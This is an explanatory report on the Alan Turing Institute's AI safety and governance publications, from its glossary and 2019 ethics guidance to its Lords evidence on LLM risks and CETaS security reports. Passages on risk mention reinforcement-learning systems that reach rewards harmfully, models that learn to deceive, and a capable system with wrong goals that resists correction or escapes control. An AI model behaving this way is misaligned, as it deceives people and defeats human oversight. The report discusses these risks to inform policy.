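# The Alan Turing Institute's publications on AI safety and governance

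## What is the Alan Turing Institute, and what guidance does it publish?

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. It is named after the mathematician and code-breaker Alan Turing and is based at the British Library in London. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, founded it in 2015, according to *The Alan Turing Institute*, a page by the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery. It началly covered only data science but added AI in 2017 on a government recommendation, and eight more universities joined the founders, according to The Conversation's profile page, *Alan Turing Institute*. Since 2023, a looser Turing University Network has been open to any UK university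 interested in the field. The institute's strategy, *Turing 2.0* (2023), states a broad purpose of doing research that will "change the world for the better".

The Turing is legally an independent charity and a registered company, with its own trustees and research programme. Most of its money comes from the government, chiefly through EPSRC, which is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the government's priorities can change. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), the chair noted that there was a new government with new priorities for science and technology.

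The Turing is easy to confuse with the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body that tests the most capable AI models. The Turing is outside government and does research, trains people and writes guidance. Nobody has to follow the guidance unless another body adopts it.

### Who speaks in which publication

The Alan Turing Institute's website lists news, podcasts, a blog and a glossary in one menu, next to a section for publications and policy submissions. A signed blog post expresses its author's view. For example, Christopher Burr wrote in 2022 about helping Camden, a London borough, with its data charter, but the institute did not take a position on data charters by publishing his post. Sometimes a whole team signs a post, as the public policy programme did in February 2024 when it offered "some thoughts" on the government's plans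 for AI regulation.

A policy submission answers a call for evidence from the government or Parliament, and is about as close as the institute comes to an official position. Research reports have named authors, who are responsible for the findings. They include the security reports of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Turing's research centre on security policy. News items summarise such research in a headline, for instance that AI could help automate around 84% of repetitive government transactions, so anyone who wants to quote that figure needs to consult the study itself.

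The Institute publishes some guidance jointly with another institution, which gives that guidance more authority. For example, the public policy programme wrote its advice on explaining AI decisions with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

### The glossary

The Turing's data science and AI glossary is for people with no training in either subject. Each entry is a short, plain paragraph without formulas, and the examples come from daily life. The entry on algorithms, for instance, mentions smartphones, sat nav and online dating. Lawyers and teachers reuse the glossary. *Law and AI* (2026), by the law firm Fieldfisher, lists words that mean one thing to lawyers and another to data scientists. It takes its technical definitions mainly from the Turing's glossary and two others, and calls all three authoritative. The *Glossary of AI Glossaries*, a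 course page last revised in March 2026, lists the Turing's first but advises readers to compare definitions across several. A few of the Turing's entries, in wording that others were already quoting in 2024, will show why this is good advice.

The Turing's glossary defines algorithmic bias as unfairness that comes from an algorithm's process or from how people implement it, and that wrongly favours or disadvantages "one group of users over another group". The entry adds that biased training data can reinforce prejudices around race, gender, sexuality, disability or ethnicity. This definition is broader than many short ones because it covers how people deploy an algorithm as well as how they build it. But it gives no test for when a difference between groups counts as unfair, and the list of prejudices omits age and religion, though British equality law protects both. "Users" is also the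 wrong word for many of the people who have most to lose, such as a claimant whose benefit stops because of an algorithm that a caseworker used. The glossary of POST, Parliament's science and technology office, is briefer but separates biased data from biased decisions by the designers, which the Turing's entry leaves the reader to infer.

The glossary entry on human-in-the-loop describes a system with a human part and an AI part, in which the human can intervene "in some significant way", such as by training, tuning or testing the algorithm. In public administration, however, the phrase usually means that a person can approve or overrule individual decisions. Under the glossary's wording, a system could qualify because an engineer tuned it before launch, even if nobody looked at any of its decisions afterwards. The entry also doesn't address whether the human has the time, information or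 authority to disagree with the system.

The Turing entry that the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces defines a large language model (LLM) as a model trained on a vast amount of text to carry out language-related tasks. It adds that LLMs power "the new generation of chatbots" and are typically simpler in design than smaller, older language models, which will puzzle most newcomers. The entry doesn't mention the best-known fault of LLMs, that they produce fluent falsehoods. Fieldfisher covers this under "hallucination", using the ICO's glossary. It cites no data-science source for "agent" and gives its own definition, an autonomous entity that perceives its environment and acts on it to achieve goals. This may be because the Turing's glossary had no usable entry for the word in January 2026, but the evidence is weak, since Fieldfisher also wrote its own definition of bias even though the Turing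 had relevant material.

### The ethics guidance of 2019

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) advises the public sector on what to do about problems such as bias. Leslie is the only named author, but a later Turing workbook, *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), describes the document as the UK government's official guidance on the subject, which the Turing produced with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service.

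Leslie's guidance starts from responsibility. When a person makes a judgement that affects someone else, we expect reasons and can hold that person to account. We cannot hold software to account in the same way, so when a public body hands part of a judgement to an algorithm, no one is clearly responsible for that part. The guidance tries to fix this with named people and written records. It has three layers, from abstract to concrete.

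- **The SUM Values** are respect, connect, care and protect. (SUM stands for "support, underwrite and motivate".) They draw on medical ethics and human rights, and a team uses them to decide whether it should build the system at all. They come in no order of priority, so the team has to weigh them when they conflict.
- **The FAST Track Principles** are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Accountability and transparency are the means by which others can hold the builders responsible. Fairness and sustainability are what the builders are responsible for.
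- **The process-based governance framework** is a plan of who does what at each stage of a project, when they must look again, and where they write it down.

The guide defines "safety" narrowly, as a part of sustainability. A safe system is accurate, reliable (it does what its designers intended), secure against attack, and robust enough to keep working under harsh conditions. Most of the guide concerns ordinary predictive models that sort people or things into categories, but Leslie also discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Leslie warns that such a system may find a way to the reward that harms people, and suggests remedies including simulation, monitoring, and a means for humans to override the system or shut it down.

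### A benefits tool, step by step

Suppose a government department wants a tool that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to be wrong, so that caseworkers can check the doubtful ones first.

Before building anything, the team carries out a Stakeholder Impact Assessment. It writes down whom the tool will affect, who among them is most vulnerable, and what exactly the tool will predict. Deciding what to predict is hard because the department's records show only which past claims investigators found to be wrong, and they may have missed others. If they looked hardest at one group, they will have found most errors there, and the model will learn that pattern as if it were a fact about claimants. Leslie wants the assessment opened to public comment at this stage if the team expects significant effects on people, as it should when household income is at stake.

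Next, the team keeps a Dataset Factsheet, a running record of where the data came from, how well they represent the population and how old they are. It also looks for hidden proxies, since a postcode can indicate ethnicity even when ethnicity is not in the data. The team then has to define a fair result, and Leslie offers six definitions, four of which compare groups. In an invented example of why the choice matters, the tool catches 80% of the wrong claims in each of two groups and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones in each.

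| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 17% | 24% |
| Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 47% | 67% |

The tool has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across the groups, so it is fair under either of those definitions. It is unfair under demographic parity, which requires it to select equal shares of each group. It is also unfair if a flag should be equally likely to be right in each group, because more than half of the flagged claimants in group A have made a correct claim, compared with a third in group B. As long as the groups differ in how many claims are wrong, no tool can satisfy all four definitions. Leslie is honest that such trade-offs are unavoidable, but leaves the choice of definition, which is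 a political question, to the project team. The team must publish its choice in plain language as a Fairness Position Statement.

In sensitive settings, Leslie favours techniques that people can follow, such as decision trees and regression, over "black box" models such as neural networks. A team that still wants to use a black box model has to weigh the risks beforehand, add tools that explain its outputs, and plan how to communicate the explanations. A claimant should hear something like "your declared rent changed twice in three months", and a caseworker should be able to judge whether that is a good reason for a check.

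Before launch, the team tests the tool, checks whether the impact assessment still holds, publishes the assessment, and sets dates for a public consultation and a review. It also trains the caseworkers, since some will trust the ranking so much that they stop thinking and others will ignore it because it came from a machine. Reviews begin after launch. If the eligibility rules changed, for example, the model would no longer reflect current claimants, a problem called concept drift, and the team would have to retrain it.

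The procedure gives the claimant some protection, because it makes a department write down choices that it might otherwise make by default and lets outsiders see several of them. But the people who want the tool also assess it, and the guidance sets no penalty for skipping a step. The binding duties come from data protection law, which, as Leslie points out, requires fairness, accountability and transparency wherever a system processes personal data. However, a public body may withhold analytics that would help people game the service, and a department that looks for fraud will be tempted to withhold most of its model on those grounds.

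### The workbooks and SAFE-D

The government's 2021 National AI Strategy called for an update to the guide. According to *AI Fairness in Practice*, Turing researchers worked on it from 2021 to 2023 with funding from the Office for AI and EPSRC, and turned the single guide into eight workbooks, with a digital platform to follow. The introductory volume, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), adds technical background, group activities and principles for responsible research.

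The Turing's later work also rearranges the principles under the name SAFE-D: sustainability and safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and data stewardship. SAFE-D narrows FAST's transparency principle to explainability and makes data a separate principle. Little of substance would change for the benefits tool, since the 2019 guidance already included the factsheet and the explanations, but a team would find it harder to treat data quality as a technical detail within fairness.

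### A method for the Council of Europe

The same approach has also been used abroad. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wanted a way to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council, one of its committees asked the Turing to prepare the original proposal. A successor committee adopted the resulting methodology, HUDERIA, on 28 November 2024.

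HUDERIA has four main parts: an analysis of the risks that arise from the system's context, engagement with the people it affects, an assessment of how severe and how likely the harms are, and a plan to reduce them. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a recruitment system found to be biased against certain groups, where the remedy might be to adjust the algorithm or add human controls. The method also requires new assessments as circumstances and technology change. The 2019 guide follows a similar pattern but assesses whether a project accords with a list of values. Under HUDERIA, the team behind the benefits tool would instead ask whether a wrong flag interferes with a claimant's privacy or equal treatment, and whether the claimant has a real way to contest it.

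HUDERIA is voluntary, and both companies and public bodies can use it. The Council of Europe calls it stand-alone guidance without legal effect. The general methodology leaves much of the practical work to a companion, the HUDERIA Model, which the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page describes as a set of tools and recommendations that the committee planned to develop in 2025. Adoption by an international body is recognition for the Turing's researchers, but it is not yet evidence that the method changes what governments build.

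### The AI Standards Hub

Technical standards specify how to test for qualities that ethics guidance may require, such as robustness, and what counts as a pass. Committees of experts write them, mostly by consensus. Organisations adopt them voluntarily, but they can still face pressure to comply. A department can make compliance a condition of the contract for its benefits tool, and an auditor can certify against the standard. A legislator can also write a broad duty into law and leave the detail to a standard, as the European Union is doing with its AI Act.

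The AI Standards Hub aims to help people find, understand and influence such standards. It is a partnership of the Turing, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. Its work has four strands: an observatory that tracks standards and policies, a community for the people who work on them, training, and research. The observatory includes a searchable database of published and forthcoming AI standards, which is useful to small charities and companies that can't follow the standards committees themselves. The Hub also runs sessions on draft standards, including one on a European standard for securing AI systems.

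At the Hub's second global summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, participants described organisations that turn to technical standards while regulation is still taking shape, White reported in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. The difficulty is that AI develops faster than people reach consensus, according to *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, an account of the summit by VSL, the Dutch measurement institute. Another theme was assurance, meaning the tests, audits and certificates that a developer uses to show others that a system deserves trust. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, by a co-organiser of the summit, argues that as people rely on AI where more is at stake, they need independent ways to verify that it is safe. The UK government held its first Digital Standards Summit in the same city directly afterwards.

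The Turing's place in the partnership looks less central than it did. Florian Ostmann, who led the institute's work on the AI Standards Hub, is now at the London School of Economics. NPL has launched a Centre for AI Measurement under Stacie Hoffmann, which gives measurement work a permanent base outside the Turing. The Hub's list of summit speakers had seven people from NPL, five from BSI and three from the Turing. Speaker numbers are only a rough guide to who does the work, though, and a Turing researcher was still supporting the Hub's development in March. By June 2026, the Hub's *Events* page listed both Glasgow meetings as past events and showed no upcoming ones.

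## How dangerous does the institute think AI is?

The fullest statement of the institute's view is the evidence that the Alan Turing Institute submitted in its own name to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023. The committee was examining how large language models would develop over the next three years, what risks they carried and whether the government's plans for regulation were adequate. Twenty-seven people contributed to the evidence, from professors to research assistants, most of them at the Turing. Documents with that many contributors tend to include everyone's concerns without ranking them, and this one gives no probability of catastrophe.

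### Immediate and speculative risks

The Turing divided the risks of LLMs into those "that affect us now" and "speculative risks and existential concerns" (existential risks threaten the survival of humanity). It complained that commentary often focuses on the speculative risks. It told the Lords that these were "worthy of consideration" but should not distract from the risks of bias, misinformation and LLMs helping malicious actors.

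The institute lists many harms from AI. Models produce convincing falsehoods, and a user who checks every answer loses much of the time saved. Models that learn from the output of other models may get worse. Models also reproduce copyrighted work and the prejudices in their training data. Training them takes a lot of energy, and some of the people who label the data work in countries with weak labour protection. A few companies may end up with most of the economic power. Criminals can use AI to produce more convincing scams, faster and with less skill. Propagandists can use it to gather scattered personal data and tailor falsehoods to individuals.

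The Turing's concerns went beyond bias and misinformation. It also warned that LLMs might guide people in making biological, nuclear and conventional weapons. It cited an experiment by Soice and colleagues (2023) in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave advice on producing them. This is weak evidence of danger, since the quoted result doesn't show whether anyone could have acted on the suggestions. Elsewhere in the submission, the Turing wrote that LLMs have no knowledge that isn't already on the internet. It thought their strength was in collecting and connecting information, which would help both scientists and weapon-makers.

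The weapons example also shows that the division between immediate and speculative risks is rough. The Turing counted help for malicious actors as an immediate risk, but in 2023 a pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help was about as speculative as the scenarios it set aside. It gave no rule for when a speculative risk becomes an immediate one. Its emphasis on the present also partly reflects the question it was asked. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, opened the first hearing by saying that members wanted to look at "the here and now", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September.

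### Risks by stage

The submission takes its map of risks from a paper of the previous month. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, sort risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise:

1. design, training and testing
2. immediate deployment and use
3. longer-term deployment and spread through society

CETaS published the paper with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The paper carries a notice that the views are the authors' own. A month later, the Turing included the scheme and some of the paper's sentences in its evidence to the Lords, which made them the institute's position.

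Janjeva and colleagues sort risks by stage because they hold that a policy works best at the point where the risk first arises. They also rank ways of reducing risk by preference. Their policies have three goals: to let the authorities see what is going on, to spread good practice, and to create incentives and enforce rules.

A model may become good at deceiving people during training without anyone having planned it. Janjeva and colleagues add that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI system follows its designer's exact intentions, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that was tuned to be helpful, harmless and truthful but still gave detailed advice on committing a robbery. Researchers suspected that its training had included too few examples of harmful questions, and that it had in effect learned to be informative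 even when that did harm. At this stage the developer can report the model's abilities to regulators and bring in outside experts to test it, and the government can require a licence or registration.

If nobody catches the problem, the model goes on sale and a fraudster uses it to write to pensioners. The useful measures are then monitoring after release, a shared record of incidents to reveal patterns, and watermarks on AI-generated content. In the third stage, deception becomes easy and common. The Turing's worst case is a democracy that can no longer sustain an informed electorate. Janjeva and colleagues want the government to track slow changes of this kind, including changes in public perceptions of AI, but measuring lost trust doesn't restore it. The example supports their preference for acting early.

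The paper acknowledges that the scheme does not measure or compare risks. A minister can use it to see where to act on deception, but not to judge whether deception matters more than energy use or job losses. The scheme also avoids the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction, because testing a system before release is useful whether the tester fears that it will explain how to commit a robbery or that it will escape human control. Perhaps that is why people who disagree about extinction could sign the same recommendations.

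### Advice on the 2023 White Paper

The government's 2023 AI White Paper proposed that existing regulators, such as those for finance and communications, apply a common set of principles in their own fields, with no new regulator. The Turing supported this approach but thought that LLMs made it harder to carry out, because the same model can be used in a bank, a hospital and a school. Some risks would be outside every regulator's remit, and where several regulators covered the same risk, they might give contradictory advice.

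The Turing recommended three changes. The White Paper's planned central function, a team to coordinate the regulators, should have a clear plan, its own expertise, independence and enough power to settle disputes. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision, should involve several regulators together. And Parliament should write the principles into law. Otherwise, each regulator would interpret them in its own way, and firms could look for the most lenient one.

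Florian Ostmann, who then led the Turing's work on AI governance, described one of the gaps to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The financial regulator can hold a bank responsible for its customer service chatbot, but its powers often don't reach the company that built the underlying model. The bank may then be unable to find out how the model works or what data went into it. Ostmann suggested common rules on what developers must disclose, and mentioned a proposal for a central register of models. At the same session, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a separate research body, pointed out that no regulator oversees benefits or tax administration in central government. It was therefore unclear who would enforce the White Paper's principles for a tool that ranks benefit claims.

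The institute also noted that the White Paper dealt mainly with unintended harm. Liability after the event may restrain a company, but it won't deter terrorists who already expect prison. That is a strong argument for controls on development, so the institute discussed compulsory audits and a licence or register for developers. It thought a register was more feasible in the near term. It also warned that the plan gave regulators new work without new money. Technical standards could not yet make up for this, since none of the 345 standards in the AI Standards Hub's database dealt specifically with LLMs.

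The Turing called open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, essential for spreading access to AI, and pointed out that most research on the safety and alignment of LLMs had relied on them. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, but people had already got round the safeguards of closed models. Open models carry a greater risk that someone will retrain them to remove their safeguards. The Turing concluded that neither kind is "inherently a safer approach" and that developers of both should assess potential harms before release.

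This is reasonable for the models of 2023, but it gives too little weight to the fact that a company can withdraw or repair a closed model, whereas nobody can recall an open one. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government taskforce that became AISI, made this point to the Lords in September. So a mistake with an open model is more serious, and the difference grows as models become more capable.

### The forecast for 2023 to 2026

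The Turing expected developers to keep building larger models despite a shortage of chips. It did not expect a major technological breakthrough, except from combining more kinds of data, or "other related technologies", in one model. It added that existing technology could have large effects without a breakthrough, especially as developers connected models to other software, and that nobody could predict what larger models would be able to do.

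The three-year forecast period ended in September 2026. Scaling did continue, and the 2023 add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code developed into agents that carry out long tasks. The Turing was also right that new abilities would be hard to predict, although such a safe claim made the forecast hard to prove wrong.

The submission was wrong about breakthroughs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The method brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The phrase "other related technologies" could be stretched to cover this, but a policymaker who relied on the submission would have expected slower progress. The Turing said, for instance, that programming assistants sometimes wrote wrong or insecure code and often needed a person to correct it, and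 it expected them to improve over time. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* was describing "breathtaking leaps" within a single year in autonomy, cyber capability and the ability to speed up AI research.

When the Lords asked Hogarth what was hype and what was reality, he said that AI was underhyped, because people don't think intuitively in exponentials. He said that more computing power over the next decade would bring "some pretty breathtaking capabilities".

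Two smaller predictions had mixed results. The Turing thought that AI-generated text on the internet might hold back later models by spoiling their training data, but any such damage didn't prevent the leaps of 2026. The Turing also foresaw that the United States might make advanced chips harder for others to obtain. In June 2026, Washington restricted models rather than chips when it temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models, according to Stan (2026) in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*.

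### What leaders and researchers have said

Jean Innes, then the Turing's incoming chief executive, gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee alongside Hogarth. She named three short-term risks: mass disinformation, effects on the labour market, and large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Innes called herself an optimist but was worried about speed. She said Britain had twelve years between the first IVF birth, in 1978, and the law that regulated the field, and added, "We do not have 12 years". Ostmann gave similar examples a month later: fraud, employment and the effect of misinformation on democracy. Both spoke for the institute and kept close to its written evidence.

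Researchers with a Turing title speak for themselves rather than for the institute, and they have not all agreed. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected comments from two of them on the day in October 2023 when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on AI risk. Anthony Cohn, a professor at Leeds who led the Turing's work on foundation models, wrote that existential risks were "certainly not imminent", but that international negotiations on regulation should begin at once because they would take a long time. He disagreed with Sunak about waiting until the technology was fully understood.

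Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at Birmingham and a Turing Fellow, went further, saying that the risks in the government's accompanying report were "not over-hyped" and that safeguards had to be in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was close. She warned that nobody can put guardrails on an open-source model or track its use, a harsher judgement than the institute had given the Lords a month earlier.

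George Williamson, who became chief executive in 2026, is the most sceptical of the group. In an interview with the Guardian in October 2026, he said, in Stan's paraphrase, that he had not seen convincing evidence for the percentages that some in the industry quote for human extinction. Someone can reject those percentages as falsely precise and still think the danger serious, but Stan also writes that Williamson doubted the claims about extinction themselves. A chief executive's opinion carries more weight than a fellow's, but it is not a considered institutional position like the 2023 evidence. It is consistent with that evidence, in which the institute had already called such risks speculative.

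### The case for greater alarm

Williamson spoke a few weeks after a public row about those percentages. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios lists others with similar fears. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

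Williamson has a point about the numbers. There are no past cases from which to calculate how likely superintelligent systems are to kill their makers, so a figure of 10% is a personal judgement, and Axios reports that inside a lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures also measure different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Some critics also suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing before its sale of shares. That seems unlikely in Hubinger's case, since few companies would want investors to hear that they have no plan for controlling their product.

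But the argument for concern doesn't depend on the percentages. It has three steps: companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what their designers intend, and a capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction. Turing researchers accepted much of the second step in 2023, when Janjeva and colleagues wrote that no known method ensures alignment. A sceptic can dispute the first step by arguing that superintelligence is far off, or the third by arguing that people would notice the problem and switch the system off. Rapid progress up to 2026 has made the first objection harder to defend.

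The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what. Williamson wants evidence that extinction is likely. Hubinger and Christiano want evidence that developers can control superintelligence before they build it, as an airline passenger expects someone to have shown that the aircraft is safe. Williamson's demand is normal in science, but there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens, and Wheeler warned in 2023 that society can't wait for evidence of harm. Regulators of dangerous products usually put the burden of proof on the maker. In 2023, the Alan Turing Institute suggested this to the Lords as an option for LLMs. Developers would have to prove that their systems have the required properties, and an expert outside body would check.

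## What do its security reports find and recommend?

In 2023 the Turing told the Lords that criminals, propagandists and weapon-makers could all use AI. CETaS, its research centre on security policy, studies such threats in more detail. The Turing launched the centre in June 2022, according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022).

CETaS gets its research questions and funding from several organisations. Two intelligence bodies commissioned its 2024 report on intelligence assessment, which the Turing's defence and security programme supported. A centre at Imperial College London that works on economic growth supported its January 2026 paper on AI assurance. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that MI5 had been a "silent partner" of the wider institute since 2017. Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva write in *CETaS Outlook* (2026)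 that CETaS staff meet government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technologies that could affect national security.

For a typical report, the researchers read the published literature, interview officials, academics and companies, and often run a workshop or a simulated crisis. The reports end with recommendations to named departments or regulators. The researchers have interviewed between 15 people, for the assurance paper, and more than 50, for an earlier report on generative AI that Safe and Trusted AI's *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024) describes. Interviews are a good way to learn what officials worry about and what their departments lack, but not how often an AI tool fails or how much crime AI causes. Many of the officials are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they said.

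### AI in intelligence assessment

GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, asked CETaS how an analyst should tell a minister that an assessment rests partly on AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports seven months of work on this question.

The Butler Review of 2004 found that key judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. British intelligence analysts now work to common standards, which require assessments to be comprehensive, rigorous, objective and auditable, among other things. AI makes it easier to produce comprehensive assessments but harder to meet the other standards.

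Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts have far more data than they can read, and that AI can find patterns in it that they would miss. An agency that refuses to use AI may therefore produce incomplete assessments, which ministers may come to value less. But AI systems output probabilities, and analysts often can't see how a system reached them. Models also tend to get worse as the world changes and no longer matches their training data, which happened in 91% of cases in one study that Hughes and colleagues cite. An analyst who relies on AI to sort material may keep searching the same part of it and neglect the rest. If one model's output becomes another's input, errors can build up without anyone noticing.

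The team interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, then ran an exercise on election security with 16 senior officials. The officials received results from an imaginary AI classifier and had to decide what to do. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used it to start an investigation, but wanted other sources before taking any high-stakes action. One official said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel able to decide. Officials who knew the technology led the discussion, which shut the others out of parts of it.

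Hughes and colleagues mainly recommended guidance on how to express AI-related uncertainty in standard terms and when to mention AI at all. Analysts would start from several technical measures, reduce them to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine those into one confidence rating. Ministers would get a plain assessment, with the technical detail on request and a short expert briefing before major decisions. Hughes and colleagues also recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence.

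A single rating can hide how often a model's flags are wrong. Suppose a model searches 10,000 social media accounts for 100 that a foreign state runs. It finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. The model is right about almost 98% of all accounts, yet fewer than a third of those it flags are foreign-run. A minister who hears only that the model is highly accurate will trust a flag far too much. Hughes and colleagues leave it to analysts to catch this, so a lot depends on how well they are trained.

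The case for adopting AI is also less well tested than the case for caution, because the study collected opinions and did not measure whether AI improves assessments. In the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings but did not commit the government to acting on them.

### Espionage and crime

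Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) reports that CETaS researchers, working with Cardiff academics, found that hostile states see British AI research as a high-priority target. They also found that awareness of this varies between universities, and that academics have little incentive to follow the government's security guidance. Spies may want the training data as much as the model. Sensitive datasets could reveal something about defence planning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*.

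CETaS wanted regular official advice on which foreign institutions are risky partners, and UKRI grants for research security. It also wanted universities to train new staff and postgraduate researchers in security as a condition of funding, the technology news site DIGIT reported. The weakest proposal was for journals to standardise risk checks before they publish AI research. AI researchers usually post their papers online before a journal accepts them, so many of the checks would come too late. Restrictions on collaboration would also reduce the openness that much safety research depends on.

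The 2025 report on crime, which CETaS wrote with Lancaster University, called for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage, but the researchers saw signs of a rapid increase, particularly in financial crime and child sexual abuse. The researchers also wanted the police to use more AI. A central unit makes sense while few officers understand the technology. It is unclear whether the government adopted the taskforce proposal or the advice on research security.

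### The market for AI assurance

Police forces and armies that adopt AI quickly need someone to check that it works. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) studied who does this now and why outside firms don't do more of it. They reviewed public documents and interviewed officials and suppliers between August and October 2025.

Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when hardly any firms could test it for them, so they built their own procedures. GCHQ has released one of its tools, Bailo, which records each model and takes it through a technical review and a policy review. The armed forces have long experience of testing dangerous equipment, but interviewees called the military's AI assurance "nascent", and one said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Many police forces have barely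 started on AI assurance. The police outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which in turn hired a private company.

Outside firms could fill the gaps, but buyers and sellers know too little about each other. A firm can't design a relevant test if it can't see classified data or find out how soldiers will use a system. A buyer without technical staff can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one, and has no certificate to go by. Buyers therefore turn to their own staff or to the few companies they have already vetted, so new firms see too little demand to invest. Slow procurement makes the problem worse. An official told the researchers that buying models the way the government buys tanks would yield "one model a decade".

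Karner and colleagues recommend certifying the firms that provide assurance, training the people who buy it, and publishing clearer requirements. One interviewee proposed a more ambitious scheme in which the government sets the pass mark, suppliers test against it, and the government then checks the result. This addresses a conflict of interest that certification alone would leave, because a tester paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Interviewees already suspected developers of judging their own work too favourably.

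Hughes and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme in 2024, but almost two years later Karner and colleagues still found no authoritative, independent organisation to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security. The government had begun to act on AI assurance more broadly before Karner and colleagues' paper came out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* set out its plans in September 2025, including a consortium that began work in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

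The economic claims need more caution. Karner and colleagues cite estimates that assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035. If the figures are comparable, they imply growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The 2035 estimate also assumes that the barriers to AI adoption disappear.

### Disinformation after attacks

In February 2026 CETaS published a study of how AI affects what people believe after terrorist attacks, riots and other crises. The team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident, as Horton reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026). The study identified at least 15 crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI played a role, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at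 Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

Sam Stockwell, a senior research associate at CETaS, explains in *Riot Starter* (2026) that people use AI to make false content, networks of fake accounts spread it, and chatbots then repeat it to anyone who asks. After the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, a website called Channel3Now published false information about the suspect. The site's owner had apparently set it up through a service that offers AI-written content as a source of passive income. Other people used AI to make songs that told listeners to "hunt down" groups they linked to the killer. After the attack on Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that seemed to show a survivor staging his injuries, which had more than 10 million views.

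Chatbots do particularly badly in the first hours of a crisis. The event is too recent to be in their training data, so they search the web, where rumours outnumber facts, and repeat the rumours confidently. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, presented old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, Grok named an innocent person as the killer.

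These cases show that AI contributes to confusion, but not how much. CETaS looked for crises in which AI had played a role, so the total of 15 doesn't measure how often AI matters or show whether the violence would have been milder without it. Ten million people may have seen the Bondi image, but some of them will have recognised it as a fake. A parliamentary inquiry into the Southport riots blamed a lack of facts about the suspect, which left a vacuum for misinformation. Rumours could have filled that vacuum without AI, and the authorities could have reduced it by releasing more facts sooner.

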